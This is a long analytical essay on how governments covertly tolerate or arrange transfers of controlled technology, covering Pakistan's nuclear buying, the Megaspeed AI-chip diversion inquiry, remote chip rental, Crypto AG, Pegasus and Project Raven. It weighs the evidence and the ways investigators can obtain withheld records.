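A government can also support a transfer by allowing it to continue. If officials know that controlled goods are reaching a prohibited user through a third country and could stop the shipments but choose not to, that user gains as much as it would from a licence. This support is hard to prove because there may be no loan, application or approval to find.

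To tell toleration from slow or weak enforcement, an inquiry needs to establish what officials knew, what they could have done and what reason they had for waiting.

The best evidence that a government knew about a diversion is a dated warning about a particular buyer, with proof that it reached someone who had the power to act. In the Matrix Churchill case, Waldegrave said that some intelligence reports had never reached him. Rumours in the trade press are not enough to show that a government knew.

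The available remedies matter because agencies often have good reasons for not acting. Prosecutors need evidence that will stand up in court, and it may be in a foreign warehouse. An export control office needs much less evidence to write to the supplier, refuse a licence or blacklist the buyer. If officials took none of these simple steps for a year or more, lack of proof is a poor excuse, particularly if the same office moved faster against similar buyers.

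Officials who tolerate a leak usually have a reason that applies to one client, such as needing its help in a war or not wanting to upset a negotiation, whereas overworked officials neglect most cases about equally. If enforcement starts soon after the reason disappears, that can be good evidence that officials tolerated the leak rather than neglected it. But the toleration is covert only if officials also hid what they knew from somebody entitled to hear it.

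### Pakistan's bomb and the Afghan war

Besides getting help from China, Pakistan bought much of its nuclear equipment from Western companies, through agents who disguised the goods or their destination. The United States cut off aid over the programme in April 1979. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, the United States needed Pakistan as the route for weapons to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress let the president waive the nuclear sanctions, and the Reagan administration promised Pakistan $3.2 billion over six years.

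A US State Department briefing paper from June 1983, since declassified, cited "unambiguous evidence" that Pakistan was pursuing nuclear weapons. A year later, customs agents in Houston arrested a Pakistani man who was trying to export 50 krytrons, high-speed switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon. He pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, and the government deported him.

Congress responded in 1985 with two laws. The Solarz amendment cut off aid to any country without nuclear weapons that illegally obtained American goods for making them, though the president could waive the penalty. The Pressler amendment, which applied only to Pakistan, required the president to certify in writing each year, before aid could be given, that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. An earlier draft would also have required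 the president to certify that Pakistan was not developing a device. The administration opposed that requirement, which no president could honestly have met.

In July 1987 customs agents arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani-born Canadian. He had tried to buy 25 tons of maraging steel, a very strong alloy used in uranium enrichment centrifuges, from a Pennsylvania company. The company alerted the government, and an undercover agent negotiated with him. A jury convicted Pervez in December, the same month Reagan certified that Pakistan had no nuclear device. In January 1988 Reagan accepted that the Solarz amendment applied to the case but waived the penalty in the national interest.

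The certifications, which continued every year until 1989, depended on the word "possess". A country that keeps the parts of a bomb in separate buildings arguably does not possess a bomb, so a president could sign without saying anything literally false. The letters sent with the last certifications noted how narrow the standard was, so legislators who read them knew that the president was not vouching for Pakistan's intentions. Judged by the certifications alone, this looks like open toleration that Congress had helped to design.

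The case for concealment rests more on Richard Barlow, a CIA analyst who tracked Pakistan's buying network and had worked on the Pervez case. By his account, a senior intelligence officer told a closed House hearing after Pervez's arrest that it was unclear whether the buyers were working for Pakistan's government, and Barlow contradicted him. The question mattered because the Solarz amendment applied only if the buyer was acting for the state. Barlow has also alleged that State Department officials tipped off Islamabad before the arrest. If so, they went beyond tolerating the network and actively helped it.

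Barlow moved to the Pentagon in 1989. That August, a Pentagon official told a House subcommittee that the F-16s the United States was selling to Pakistan could not deliver nuclear weapons without major modifications. Barlow had concluded that Pakistan could adapt the planes to do so, and he told his superiors that the testimony was wrong. Within days they moved to dismiss him, and the Pentagon suspended his security clearance, which it later restored. The Pentagon denied that it had retaliated. The inspectors general of three agencies investigated and disagreed about whether it had.

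Defenders of the policy say that the Afghan war took priority, that aid gave Washington some influence over the nuclear programme, and that Congress understood the trade-off. Because Congress had authorised the waivers, the last point is a strong defence of the aid, but it is a much weaker defence of the testimony. If the war justified continuing the aid, officials could have told the committees in closed session how far Pakistan's programme had advanced and asked for another waiver. They had no need to understate the evidence unless they expected members to refuse.

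The timing suggests, but does not prove, that U.S. tolerance depended on Pakistan's usefulness in the Afghan war. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. President George H. W. Bush certified Pakistan for aid once more that October, then declined to do so in October 1990, and the aid stopped. Pakistan had become less useful by then, but intelligence agencies had also reportedly concluded that it had made the cores for bombs, and either would explain the change.

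### Megaspeed

American investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, of passing Nvidia's AI chips to Chinese customers. No charges against it are public. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and China denies the allegation.

The Commerce and Justice departments published a timeline on 17 November 2026, which MeriTalk summarised. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), a lawyers' analysis that dates the statement a day earlier, adds that Commerce first noticed suspicious activity through its own monitoring of chip diversion. The departments' timeline omits several events that the press has reported, citing unnamed officials. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) collects those reports and marks them as allegations. Together, these sources give the following sequence.

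| Date | Event | On whose word |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation | Both departments |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Both departments |
| June 2025 | American agents and Singaporean police inspect Megaspeed and interview its chief executive; Nvidia puts the company on its "no sell" list | Both departments |
| August 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel writes to the investigators, saying that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had permitted the contact; they decline to meet | Unnamed official, New York Times |
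| September 2025 | Singapore asks the United States for help with its own inquiry | Singapore, Washington Post |
| Later in 2025 | Commerce pauses its work at Justice's request | Unnamed sources, New York Times |
| Undated | Justice takes the lead in a criminal investigation | Both departments |
| 13 November 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says other agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed for months | Bessent |
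| 24 November 2026 | Commerce adds Megaspeed to the Entity List | Commerce |

Criticism centres on the 17 months between the inspection and the blacklisting. According to *Maria Cantwell accuses Lutnick of delaying action* (Reuters, in Hindustan Times), Bessent said the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative's office had all favoured listing the company, but that Commerce had not. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Howard Lutnick on 15 November that his department had "delayed action on repeated national security warnings". *US senator demands 'immediate action' on China AI chip loopholes* (Yeni Şafak) reports that she also cited press accounts of the suspended inquiry and the lack of any interim export ban.

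A Commerce spokesperson said the department had been "aggressively enforcing its rules" and had acted "strictly by the book". Lutnick's spokesperson declined to comment on Cantwell's letter. In their joint statement, the departments credited Commerce's investigators with starting the case and promised to prosecute any criminal conduct. They also pointed to 17 people charged in six other chip-smuggling investigations. These prosecutions are evidence that the government did not ignore smuggling in general, but they do not explain why it waited in this case.

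Commerce knew enough by June 2025 to suspect Megaspeed. It had asked for the sales records and sent agents to the site, and the supplier had cut the company off. CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* reports that Nvidia's chief executive later told senators the company was cut off because some of its employees had not wanted Nvidia's representatives to examine their systems. He also said he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, but acknowledged that it might have been smuggling them in 2025. Nobody has published evidence that a particular Megaspeed chip reached China.

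Commerce did not need proof to list Megaspeed. Under the export regulations, officials need only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that a company poses a significant risk to national security or foreign policy. Commerce could also have sent Nvidia and its resellers an is-informed letter requiring a licence for anything bound for Megaspeed. Instead, the ban on sales to Megaspeed depended on Nvidia. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 approvals, said that Megaspeed kept buying chips after the "no sell" decision, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). He asked whether Nvidia's ban had covered two affiliates, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International.

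A company's own blacklist binds nobody else, so a reseller could lawfully have kept supplying Megaspeed where no licence was required. The government's listing is broader but may still have gaps. According to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), it covers Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Speedmatrix. The second affiliate may not be listed, because "PT" usually marks an Indonesian company and Indonesia is not among those countries. Commerce has suspended until January 2027 a rule that would have automatically extended listings to majority-owned subsidiaries, so for now it has to name each one.

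Bessent explained the delay by saying that Commerce "has the pen", which may describe how the system works in practice. Under the regulations, though, a committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, with Treasury where appropriate, decides on additions to the list by majority vote, and any member can propose one. If three of the agencies Bessent named wanted Megaspeed listed, an inquiry should ask whether any of them formally proposed it, when the committee voted and what happened next. A proposal that Commerce never circulated would be strong evidence that Commerce stalled, but if nobody made one, responsibility for the delay is shared more widely than Bessent suggested.

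Commerce's best reason to delay listing Megaspeed is the criminal case. Agencies commonly pause inquiries when prosecutors ask, because parallel interviews can spoil evidence and a public listing can alert suspects. Megaspeed already knew it was under investigation, because agents had interviewed its chief executive on the premises. But a listing might still have warned its customers, and prosecutors may have wanted to watch where the chips went. If so, they probably made a written request to Commerce. A request only to stop interviewing witnesses would not have prevented Commerce from listing the company.

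Other possible reasons for delay reflect less well on the government. Reuters had reported that Commerce held off other listings to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, and delay over Megaspeed would fit that pattern. Cantwell raised financial motives, including the 25 per cent charge on certain chips sold to China, which she thought gave the government an incentive to approve exports. She also pointed to a reported $1.2 billion Nvidia stake that Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial firm now run by Lutnick's sons, held when he was nominated.

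The charge is a weak explanation for this case, because no one pays it on smuggled chips, and customers who can get those have less need to buy the taxed ones. The stake would matter more if someone showed that it influenced a decision. A financial firm can hold shares for clients or for trading, and Public Trust Tracker notes that there is no record of a payment to an official. When asked about Lutnick on 16 November, President Trump said, "He might have delayed it."

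The allegation about Nvidia's lawyer is also ambiguous. According to the New York Times, the investigators forwarded the lawyer's emails to their superiors, and within hours Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Someone trying to protect a company would be unlikely to put that in writing, unless he wanted it on the record. It would help to know what Kessler had told Nvidia beforehand and whether he had any part in the later pause.

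The Singaporean government's complaint that it received "limited information or assistance" from Washington may be stronger evidence of tolerance. A staff shortage would not easily explain the lack of help, since sharing shipping records with a friendly police force takes little work and would have let Singapore do the investigating. American prosecutors may have had legal reasons to withhold evidence, but the departments have not addressed this.

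On the public record, officials suspected Megaspeed and had an easy remedy that they did not use, but their reason for waiting remains unknown. This justifies an inquiry into whether they tolerated diversion, but it is not enough to conclude that they did. Whether any toleration was covert depends on what Commerce told the committees entitled to licensing information between June 2025 and November 2026, and nobody has yet published those exchanges.

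Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, told the Commerce Department to keep all its records on Nvidia and Megaspeed and summoned Kessler, according to Townhall's *Howard Lutnick Agrees to Testify on NVIDIA* (2026). Lutnick agreed to testify, withdrew and then agreed again. Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear on 17 December.

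### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use restricted chips without smuggling them. It can open an account with a data centre in Malaysia, send its code and training data over the internet, train a model there and download the weights. The chips stay in Malaysia, so customs inspections cannot detect this.

After the United States tightened its controls on sales to China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips. The National Law Review attributes this largely to data centres built to serve Chinese customers, along with some probable smuggling. Cantwell's letter cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. There has also been concern that chips in the United Arab Emirates could reach China.

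The trade showed up in import statistics, so officials could hardly have missed it. Their strongest defence is that they lacked the power to stop it, since BIS had advised that renting was not an export. CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) describes a bill to change that. The House passed it in January 2026, but it did not become law.

This defence became less convincing in November, when BIS issued a rule on remote access without any new statute. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Export control offices rarely make such announcements, and WilmerHale takes this one as a sign of a split within the government. An investigator could ask for earlier drafts and the objections to them to find out whether Commerce had doubted its legal authority or disliked the policy.

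Guidance that BIS issued on 31 May 2026 confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement still covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries in third countries (CM Trade Law, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*, 2026). But according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* (2026), BIS also told genuine data-centre operators who were otherwise complying with the rules that, "until further notice", they need not stop using their chips because of the guidance. BIS announced this toleration to the whole industry, so it was not covert, and it gave operators who had bought chips in good faith time to adjust.

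### What the threshold of 12 million allows

The November rule lets a foreign data centre provide up to 12 million units of total processing performance to companies from Macau or countries under an American arms embargo before its chip suppliers need a licence. There are 22 such countries, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

BIS rates a chip by doubling the number of multiply-and-add operations it can perform per second, in trillions, and multiplying the result by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, for years the standard chip for training AI models, performs about 989.5 trillion such operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its rating is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832.

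The H100 and H200 are each rated at 15,832 units, so a data centre can provide embargoed customers with up to 757 of these chips in total and stay under the limit of 12,000,000. The chips usually come in servers of eight, so at most 94 full servers are allowed. The Biden administration's abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million units a year without a licence, or about 1,700 of these chips.

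Even 757 chips are useful. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a variant of the H100 with the same rating but slower connections between chips. At the same efficiency, 757 chips running continuously would finish that run in about five months. Training the largest models of 2026 would take far longer, but adapting an existing model or running one for a modest number of users needs much less computing power.

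The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of "linked" data centres that share resources and workloads. A customer could therefore rent several hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators. The centres would probably count as linked if the customer trained one model across all of them, but might not if it used them for separate jobs. BIS also says that, under its 2023 rule, a licence is required if an embargoed company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. On that reading, a 500-chip data centre rented mainly to one Chinese company would need a licence despite being well below the new threshold.

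The US rule on remote access covers computing power used to train or supply a model for an embargoed company, even if another firm holds the account, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as an online shop's suggestions, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. An operator might misdescribe other work as a recommendation system, so these reports are worth comparing with what the customer runs.

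Enforcing the rule depends heavily on paperwork from the data centres. Before selling chips, a supplier must obtain the operator's checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the operator refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. Nvidia would therefore find it harder to sell to a company that would not let it inspect the systems, as Nvidia said happened with Megaspeed. An investigator can ask for the same customer checks and compare them with the operator's invoices, since a shell company may declare a respectable owner while somebody else pays the bills.

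Data centres that already provided significant computing power to embargoed companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. BIS has also told companies that broke the 2023 rule to report themselves. Licence applications and self-reports from this period should show how much computing power Chinese companies had been renting, and from whom. A committee could then compare those figures with BIS's internal assessments from 2023 onwards to see how much officials already knew about the rentals. Proposed chip location checks would not supply this information, because a chip rented to a Chinese company is still where its owner said it would be.

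## Agencies that supply clients through companies and contractors

Officials who want more say over what a client gets can arrange the supply themselves under a company's name, rather than tolerate a leak and leave the client to find its own suppliers. An agency may secretly own the company, pay an independent one to equip the client, or license contractors whose staff it trained. The invoices look commercial in all these cases, so an inquiry has to work out who was really paying and giving the orders.

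### Crypto AG and its secret owners

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, made machines that many governments used to encrypt their diplomatic and military messages. In 1951 its founder, Boris Hagelin, met the cryptographer William Friedman, who was acting for American intelligence. According to the National Security Archive (2020), a research institute at George Washington University, the meeting reportedly led to a "gentlemen's understanding" that gave the United States control over the company's devices. When Hagelin retired in 1970, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company together.

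Crypto AG sold some customers machines with weakened encryption that its owners could break. More than 120 countries bought from it, including Iran and Saudi Arabia but never the Soviet Union or China, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020). A law firm in Liechtenstein registered the ownership, and the BND used the German company Siemens, which gave Crypto AG technical and business support, as cover for its involvement. Ordinary employees did not know who owned the firm. Crypto AG also made money from the countries it deceived. Its sales exceeded 51 million Swiss francs in 1975 (about $19 million then), and the agencies shared the profits, reportedly in cash handed over in underground garages.

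The buyers received weaker protection than they had paid for, so the state was not strengthening a client. The case is still useful evidence of how long an agency can hide its ownership of a supplier and what eventually exposes it.

### What Swiss intelligence knew

In 1977 Crypto AG's former head of research and development told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it weaken machines meant for export. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), by the parliamentary delegation that oversees the Swiss intelligence services (GPDel), reports that the army's signals office advised the police to get a suspect machine from abroad, which took until 1982. A year later the office could neither prove nor refute the claim, although the machine's circuits did not match its user manual.

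The police investigated again in 1994. Iran had imprisoned a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, for nine months and accused him of spying. The company dismissed him soon after his release, and the Swiss media took up his case. Police interviewed him and 20 other people with past or present ties to the company, but only two could offer more than hearsay about manipulated machines. The police traced the company's ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital, and closed the inquiry in 1995 without finding the owners.

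The Swiss foreign intelligence service had learned in the autumn of 1993 that American and German agencies owned Crypto AG and that the company exported machines with breakable encryption, but it told the police that it had no sign of foreign agencies behind the company. GPDel concluded that the service had put its own intelligence gathering and its relations with the Americans above the criminal investigation, a choice that only political leaders were entitled to make.

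Within the service, only its head and one or two others knew. No defence minister learned the truth until August 2019. The parliamentary delegation had followed the police inquiry in 1994 and asked about cryptology in 2007 and 2009, but the defence ministry did not mention the company to it until November 2019. At that point, the service's director called the affair historical and said that neither his service nor its predecessors had had links to Crypto AG in the matter. From old operational files that the service had kept in a converted military bunker, the delegation later found that there had been links.

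The evidence is less clear on whether Georg Stucky, a member of parliament who joined Crypto AG's board in 1992, knew who owned the company. According to an internal CIA history of the operation and other files, the company's managers told him in 1994. Stucky said in 2020 that he had not known. According to the CIA history, he also passed this on to the defence minister of the time. The minister thought they had probably discussed the company but did not remember hearing about its owners. The delegation found the history authentic, though often imprecise and sometimes wrong about Swiss events, so it could not settle the point.

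One part of the affair does resemble support for a client. In the 2000s the Swiss service obtained the technical details of the weakened encryption with American consent and built them into its system for intercepting foreign communications. The United States thus gave a foreign agency a capability, and the agency's leaders hid this from their minister. GPDel found the cooperation lawful but thought it wrong that successive ministers had not known. It also held that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did, because the Swiss and American services had acted by agreement. Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France also exchanged the same algorithms in a secret alliance called Maximator, according to Electrospaces' *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020).

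The BND left the operation in 1993 and sold its half to the CIA, which dissolved the company in 2018. The operation became public in February 2020, after journalists obtained a copy of the CIA's history of the operation that the Germans had received around 2005. The CIA declined to comment. Swiss officials suspended the general export licences of Crypto AG's two successor companies and filed a criminal complaint about incomplete export declarations. GPDel thought the suspension was unjustified and the complaint was an attempt to pass a political problem to the courts.

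### Pegasus for Djibouti

Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments, takes over a mobile phone and gives the operator access to its messages, calls and microphone. According to a New York Times Magazine investigation, excerpted in Hot Air's *The battle for the world's most powerful cyberweapon* (2022), the CIA "arranged and paid for" the government of Djibouti's purchase of Pegasus in 2018 to help an ally fight terrorism. Djibouti hosts a large American military base. A later New York Times report, reprinted by Reader Supported News as *How the Global Spyware Industry Spiraled Out of Control*, adds that Djibouti used the tool for at least a year.

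By this account, the CIA paid for what NSO delivered, and reporters made the purchase public more than three years later. The CIA has not publicly confirmed the purchase, and nobody has published a record of what it told Congress. Whether the purchase was covert support depends on that record. Even if the agency's lawyers treated it as cooperation with a partner service that needed no presidential finding, the agency should have reported it to the intelligence committees as a significant activity. An aide could ask which part of the CIA's budget paid for it, which legal category the lawyers chose, and who in Congress knew of it before January 2022.

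Israel's defence ministry may also have evidence. NSO needs a licence from the ministry to export Pegasus, so the ministry should have a file that names the user in Djibouti and perhaps whoever paid.

GigaLaw's *Israel Using Pegasus Spyware as Part of Its National Security Strategy* summarises the magazine's finding that Israel controls exports of Pegasus as it does conventional weapons, and uses them to advance its interests abroad. The sales brought Israel diplomatic influence in countries including India and Panama, according to the University of Toronto's Munk School. The New York Times found that they also helped Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu secure the Abraham Accords, the 2020 agreements that established relations between Israel and several Arab states. His spokesperson denied that Netanyahu had offered such systems in return for political concessions and said that the defence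 ministry approved and supervised every sale.

The buyers abused Pegasus. Mexico used it against journalists and dissidents as well as gangsters, and Saudi Arabia used it against women's rights activists, according to the excerpt in Hot Air. But many countries routinely license weapons for diplomatic advantage, and nobody has shown that Israeli officials hid the sales from anyone in Israel with a legal right to know. The licence file would probably not record what the government hoped to get in return, so an investigator would need the diplomatic papers from the same weeks to prove a bargain, especially if officials had first refused a licence and then changed their minds.

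A contractor can also hide a purchase from the government it works for. In November 2021, days after the US Commerce Department blacklisted NSO, an American company acting for the government signed a contract for an NSO tool that tracks the location of phones. The New York Times revealed the contract in 2023, in a report that the Deccan Herald reprinted as *A front company and a fake identity*. An American official told the Times that such a contract would violate the president's new executive order on spyware. An internal FBI inquiry later found that the FBI was the customer. The bureau cancelled the contract and said that its contractor, Riva Networks, had misled it. The tool was for American use rather than for a client, but the case shows that an agency can sincerely deny a purchase that was made for it.

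### Project Raven

Americans supplied skills as well as tools to Project Raven, a clandestine unit that helped the United Arab Emirates (UAE) spy on its enemies. Former American intelligence staff worked in the unit, which Reuters revealed in 2019, according to Fox Business' *Ex-US intelligence operatives in UAE hacking case to cooperate with FBI*.

In 2008 the consulting firm of Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism adviser, began helping the UAE set up a unit to track terrorists. Clarke told Reuters that the State Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had approved the plan. CyberPoint, a contractor in Maryland, later took over under a State Department licence. The licence barred CyberPoint from targeting Americans and required it to get US government approval before passing on information about breaking codes or attacking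 computer networks.

Around the start of 2016 the UAE moved the project to an Emirati company, DarkMatter, and many of the Americans changed employers. CyberPoint's licence did not cover their work there. Three of them, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, became senior managers, although the Justice Department says they had been told several times that they needed their own licence. According to The Record's *US fines former NSA employees who provided hacker-for-hire services to UAE*, they helped the company develop and use at least two hacking tools. The State Department later classed at least one of these tools as a controlled defence article.

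The three men settled with the Justice Department in September 2021, agreeing to pay $750,000, $600,000 and $335,000, according to Zero Day's *Former NSA Hacker Describes Being Recruited for UAE Spy Program*. They also had to cooperate with investigators and cut all ties with Emirati intelligence and police agencies. In return, the government would drop the case after three years. Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *3 former U.S. officials charged in United Arab Emirates hacking scheme* reports that they did not dispute the alleged facts. The settlement therefore established that an unlicensed transfer took place, but there was no trial, so no court examined what American agencies had known.

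The UAE paid for the unit and directed it. The American role is well documented only for the licensed years. The NSA declined to comment on Reuters' findings, which came largely from former members of the unit, including one who had discovered that it was targeting Americans. The prosecution suggests that Washington did not approve of the later work, but departments do not always act together, as the Matrix Churchill prosecution showed. A committee would learn more from the State Department's licence file, any change to the licence in 2015 or 2016, and anything the NSA wrote when the staff moved to DarkMatter.

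The licence conditions bound CyberPoint, but the staff who left took their skills to DarkMatter. A licence to advise a client on AI for network defence would carry the same risk if the engineers later joined a local company and worked on attack tools.

### Drones among Russia, Iran, China and North Korea

Governments hostile to the United States also supply one another through companies, and their legislatures and courts are unlikely to publish files on these transfers. Kempkey and colleagues describe a trade in battlefield lessons among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but this is a general flow of knowledge. For a particular transfer, an investigator still has to find out who ordered it and whether it included any AI.

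The AI in an attack drone is usually software, run on a small on-board computer, that recognises a target in the camera's pictures and steers towards it. This helps when jamming has cut off the pilot or satellite navigation. Iran supplied Russia with Shahed attack drones and helped it make them at a factory in Tatarstan. In mid-2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Shahed carrying a camera and an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer that can run such software. Ordinary resellers sell the Jetson, so finding one in the wreckage does not show which government, if either, provided the AI.

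The best evidence of disguised supply through companies concerns China and Russia. Reuters reported in July 2025, citing documents and European security officials, that Chinese drone engines were reaching the Russian state-owned arms maker Kupol through front companies that labelled them as refrigeration units. In September it reported that Chinese drone specialists had visited Kupol to do technical work on military drones. The false labels show that somebody wanted to deceive customs officers or sanctions investigators, but not that the Chinese government gave the order. The reported shipments also involved drone engines rather than AI.

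There is less evidence on North Korea. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence chief, Kyrylo Budanov, said that Russia had agreed to help North Korea produce Shahed-type drones. North Korean state media had reported in March that Kim Jong Un had watched a test of AI-equipped attack drones. That test does not confirm Budanov's claim, because he was describing help with production that had yet to take effect.

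### Satellite imagery for Iran and the Houthis

Some transfers of satellite capability to Iran have been public, such as Russia's August 2022 launch of Khayyam, an imaging satellite that Iran said was for civilian purposes. Supplying imagery to the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that has attacked ships in the Red Sea, is much more sensitive. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2024, citing unnamed people, that Russia had given the Houthis satellite data for targeting ships, passed on through members of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

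On 17 April 2025 the US State Department accused a Chinese company, Chang Guang Satellite Technology, of directly supporting Houthi attacks on American interests. It also said that Beijing had continued to support the company after the United States raised the issue privately. Chang Guang runs commercial imaging satellites, and its founders include the government of Jilin province and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. As with Italy's ownership of BNL, public ownership is not evidence that a government chose the company's customers.

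The private approaches could be stronger evidence. If American diplomats gave Beijing dates, customers and images, and the sales continued, there would be a fairly good case that Beijing deliberately tolerated them. The State Department did not publish any such details. It also did not say that the company had supplied AI analysis, such as software that identifies warships in images. Such software would greatly help a group with few trained analysts, but imagery alone could also help it aim.

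| Transfer | Has anyone shown state direction? | Reply of those accused |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian drones and factory help for Russia | Yes for the drones, no for the AI computer | Iran admitted sending a small number before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 |
| Chinese engines and specialists for Kupol | No; American officials said in 2024 that they had seen no sign that Beijing knew of Kupol's drone project in China | China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the trade and that China controls exports of drone parts |
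| Russian help with North Korean drones | No; Ukraine alleges it | Neither government has confirmed it |
| Russian satellite data for the Houthis | No; unnamed people allege it | Russia has not confirmed it |
| Chang Guang's imagery for the Houthis | No; the United States alleges that Beijing backed the company | The company called the accusation a fabrication; the foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the matter |

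Ukraine and the United States made several of these allegations against governments they oppose. The allegations deserve consideration because both countries have access to wreckage and intercepted messages that reporters lack, but the countries' opposition to those governments is a reason to ask for the underlying evidence before relying on an allegation in a report or a court.

### Signs of a state behind the company

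Investigators can start with the money. If a client receives an expensive system without paying for it, someone else paid, as apparently happened with Djibouti, and the supplier's invoices should show who. The Iran–Contra companies also spent money that had not come from ordinary customers. But aid agencies openly pay other people's bills, so a payment matters most as evidence if it is missing from the payer's accounts. Sound finances do not rule out covert government involvement. Crypto AG was profitable, so an auditor who looked only for unexplained subsidies would have found nothing wrong.

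A supplier's ownership may reveal government involvement. Plenty of family firms hold their shares through a foundation in Liechtenstein, usually keeping the owners secret for tax or inheritance reasons. Crypto AG's secrecy was stranger because it sold encryption machines to governments and refused to tell the Swiss police who owned it, even after newspapers had accused it of working for foreign spies. The police also noticed hints that it sold machines of two different qualities. With AI, investigators can similarly check whether one client received a version of a model with fewer safeguards than the version supplied to other customers in the same market, and who asked for it.

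Licences are suspicious when they do not fit the work or the office's usual practice. A licence for training and advice should not lead to a finished hacking tool, and a shipment of refrigeration units should not go to a drone factory. It also helps to compare processing times for similar applications and check whether officials waived a condition for only one applicant. If officials sped up an application because of a real emergency, they should have recorded what it was in the file.

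Shared careers alone are weak evidence that an agency is working through a company, because former intelligence officers often take jobs with contractors and clients hire them for their skill. Peng Xiao, chief executive of the Emirati AI company G42, once ran a subsidiary of DarkMatter, which is a reason to look into the connection but not evidence of wrongdoing. The evidence is stronger if a whole team leaves one agency for one company within a few months, keeps its security clearances and continues to report to former colleagues. Agencies usually require staff with clearances to seek approval for foreign work, so there should be signed and dated forms.

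An agency may also protect the company from other parts of the government. It may ask the police to drop an inquiry, or assure them there is nothing to find, as Swiss intelligence did in the 1990s. Such a request is sometimes proper, for instance when it protects an informant. Investigators should ask the agency for a written answer signed by a named official, even if they expect a denial, because a later inquiry can compare that answer with the agency's files.

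## Getting records that officials withhold

Much of the evidence an inquiry needs is in the files of the people it suspects. In the Iraqi, Iran–Contra and Gulf arms cases, officials claimed privilege, sent Congress edited answers, destroyed papers or dismissed the investigator. Investigators got most of the records, often by finding a copy that the officials did not control, but it took from three months to seven years.

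### Executive privilege and the Iraq directive

Executive privilege is a president's claim to keep advice and internal discussion from Congress and the courts. In October 1989, President George H. W. Bush signed National Security Directive 26, which set policy towards Iraq. Henry Gonzalez, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House Banking Committee, asked for the directive while investigating BNL's loans, and the White House refused. *Gonzalez's Iraq Expose* (Lardner, 1992), a Washington Post article, summarized the directive's main points from other documents.

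Those documents existed because officials had used the directive to win arguments with other agencies. A report to Secretary of State James Baker cited it in recommending $1 billion of farm guarantees. Baker's deputy quoted it when he urged the Treasury and the budget office to drop their objections, and a State Department representative invoked it at the meeting that approved the money. Together these papers showed that the president had ordered closer economic and political ties with Iraq. An investigator who cannot get a directive can therefore ask every agency that had to carry it out for any paper that mentions it.

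Gonzalez published what he had by reading it into the Congressional Record, usually to an almost empty chamber. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate. House aides told Lardner that nobody had put so many classified documents into the Record since the Vietnam War. Because of these disclosures, Attorney General William Barr told Gonzalez in May 1992 that the executive branch would send him no more classified papers unless he promised to protect them.

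Gonzalez also got help from abroad. He told the House in January 1993 that Barr and his predecessor had ordered the Federal Reserve and other bodies not to give his committee documents, and that an Italian Senate commission investigating BNL had supplied the same documents. He had earlier shared his own material with the Italians, who had received few documents themselves. American privilege does not bind a foreign legislature or police force. In the Megaspeed case, Singapore's investigators may have shipping records. They may also have a reason to exchange information, since they have complained about how little Washington told them.

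His committee's subpoenas achieved less. By his account, the White House, the CIA and several departments withheld hundreds of documents, some under subpoena, until the administration left office. To enforce a subpoena against officials, the House usually has to hold them in contempt and then persuade the Justice Department or a court to act, which can take longer than a committee has.

Gonzalez's documents are more reliable than his conclusions. He reasoned that Bush must have known what Iraq was buying because Britain would surely have shared its intelligence on Matrix Churchill. Staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the CIA received reports on the company from March 1989, but that nobody had told the agency about British sources inside the company. These findings do not show what information reached Bush.

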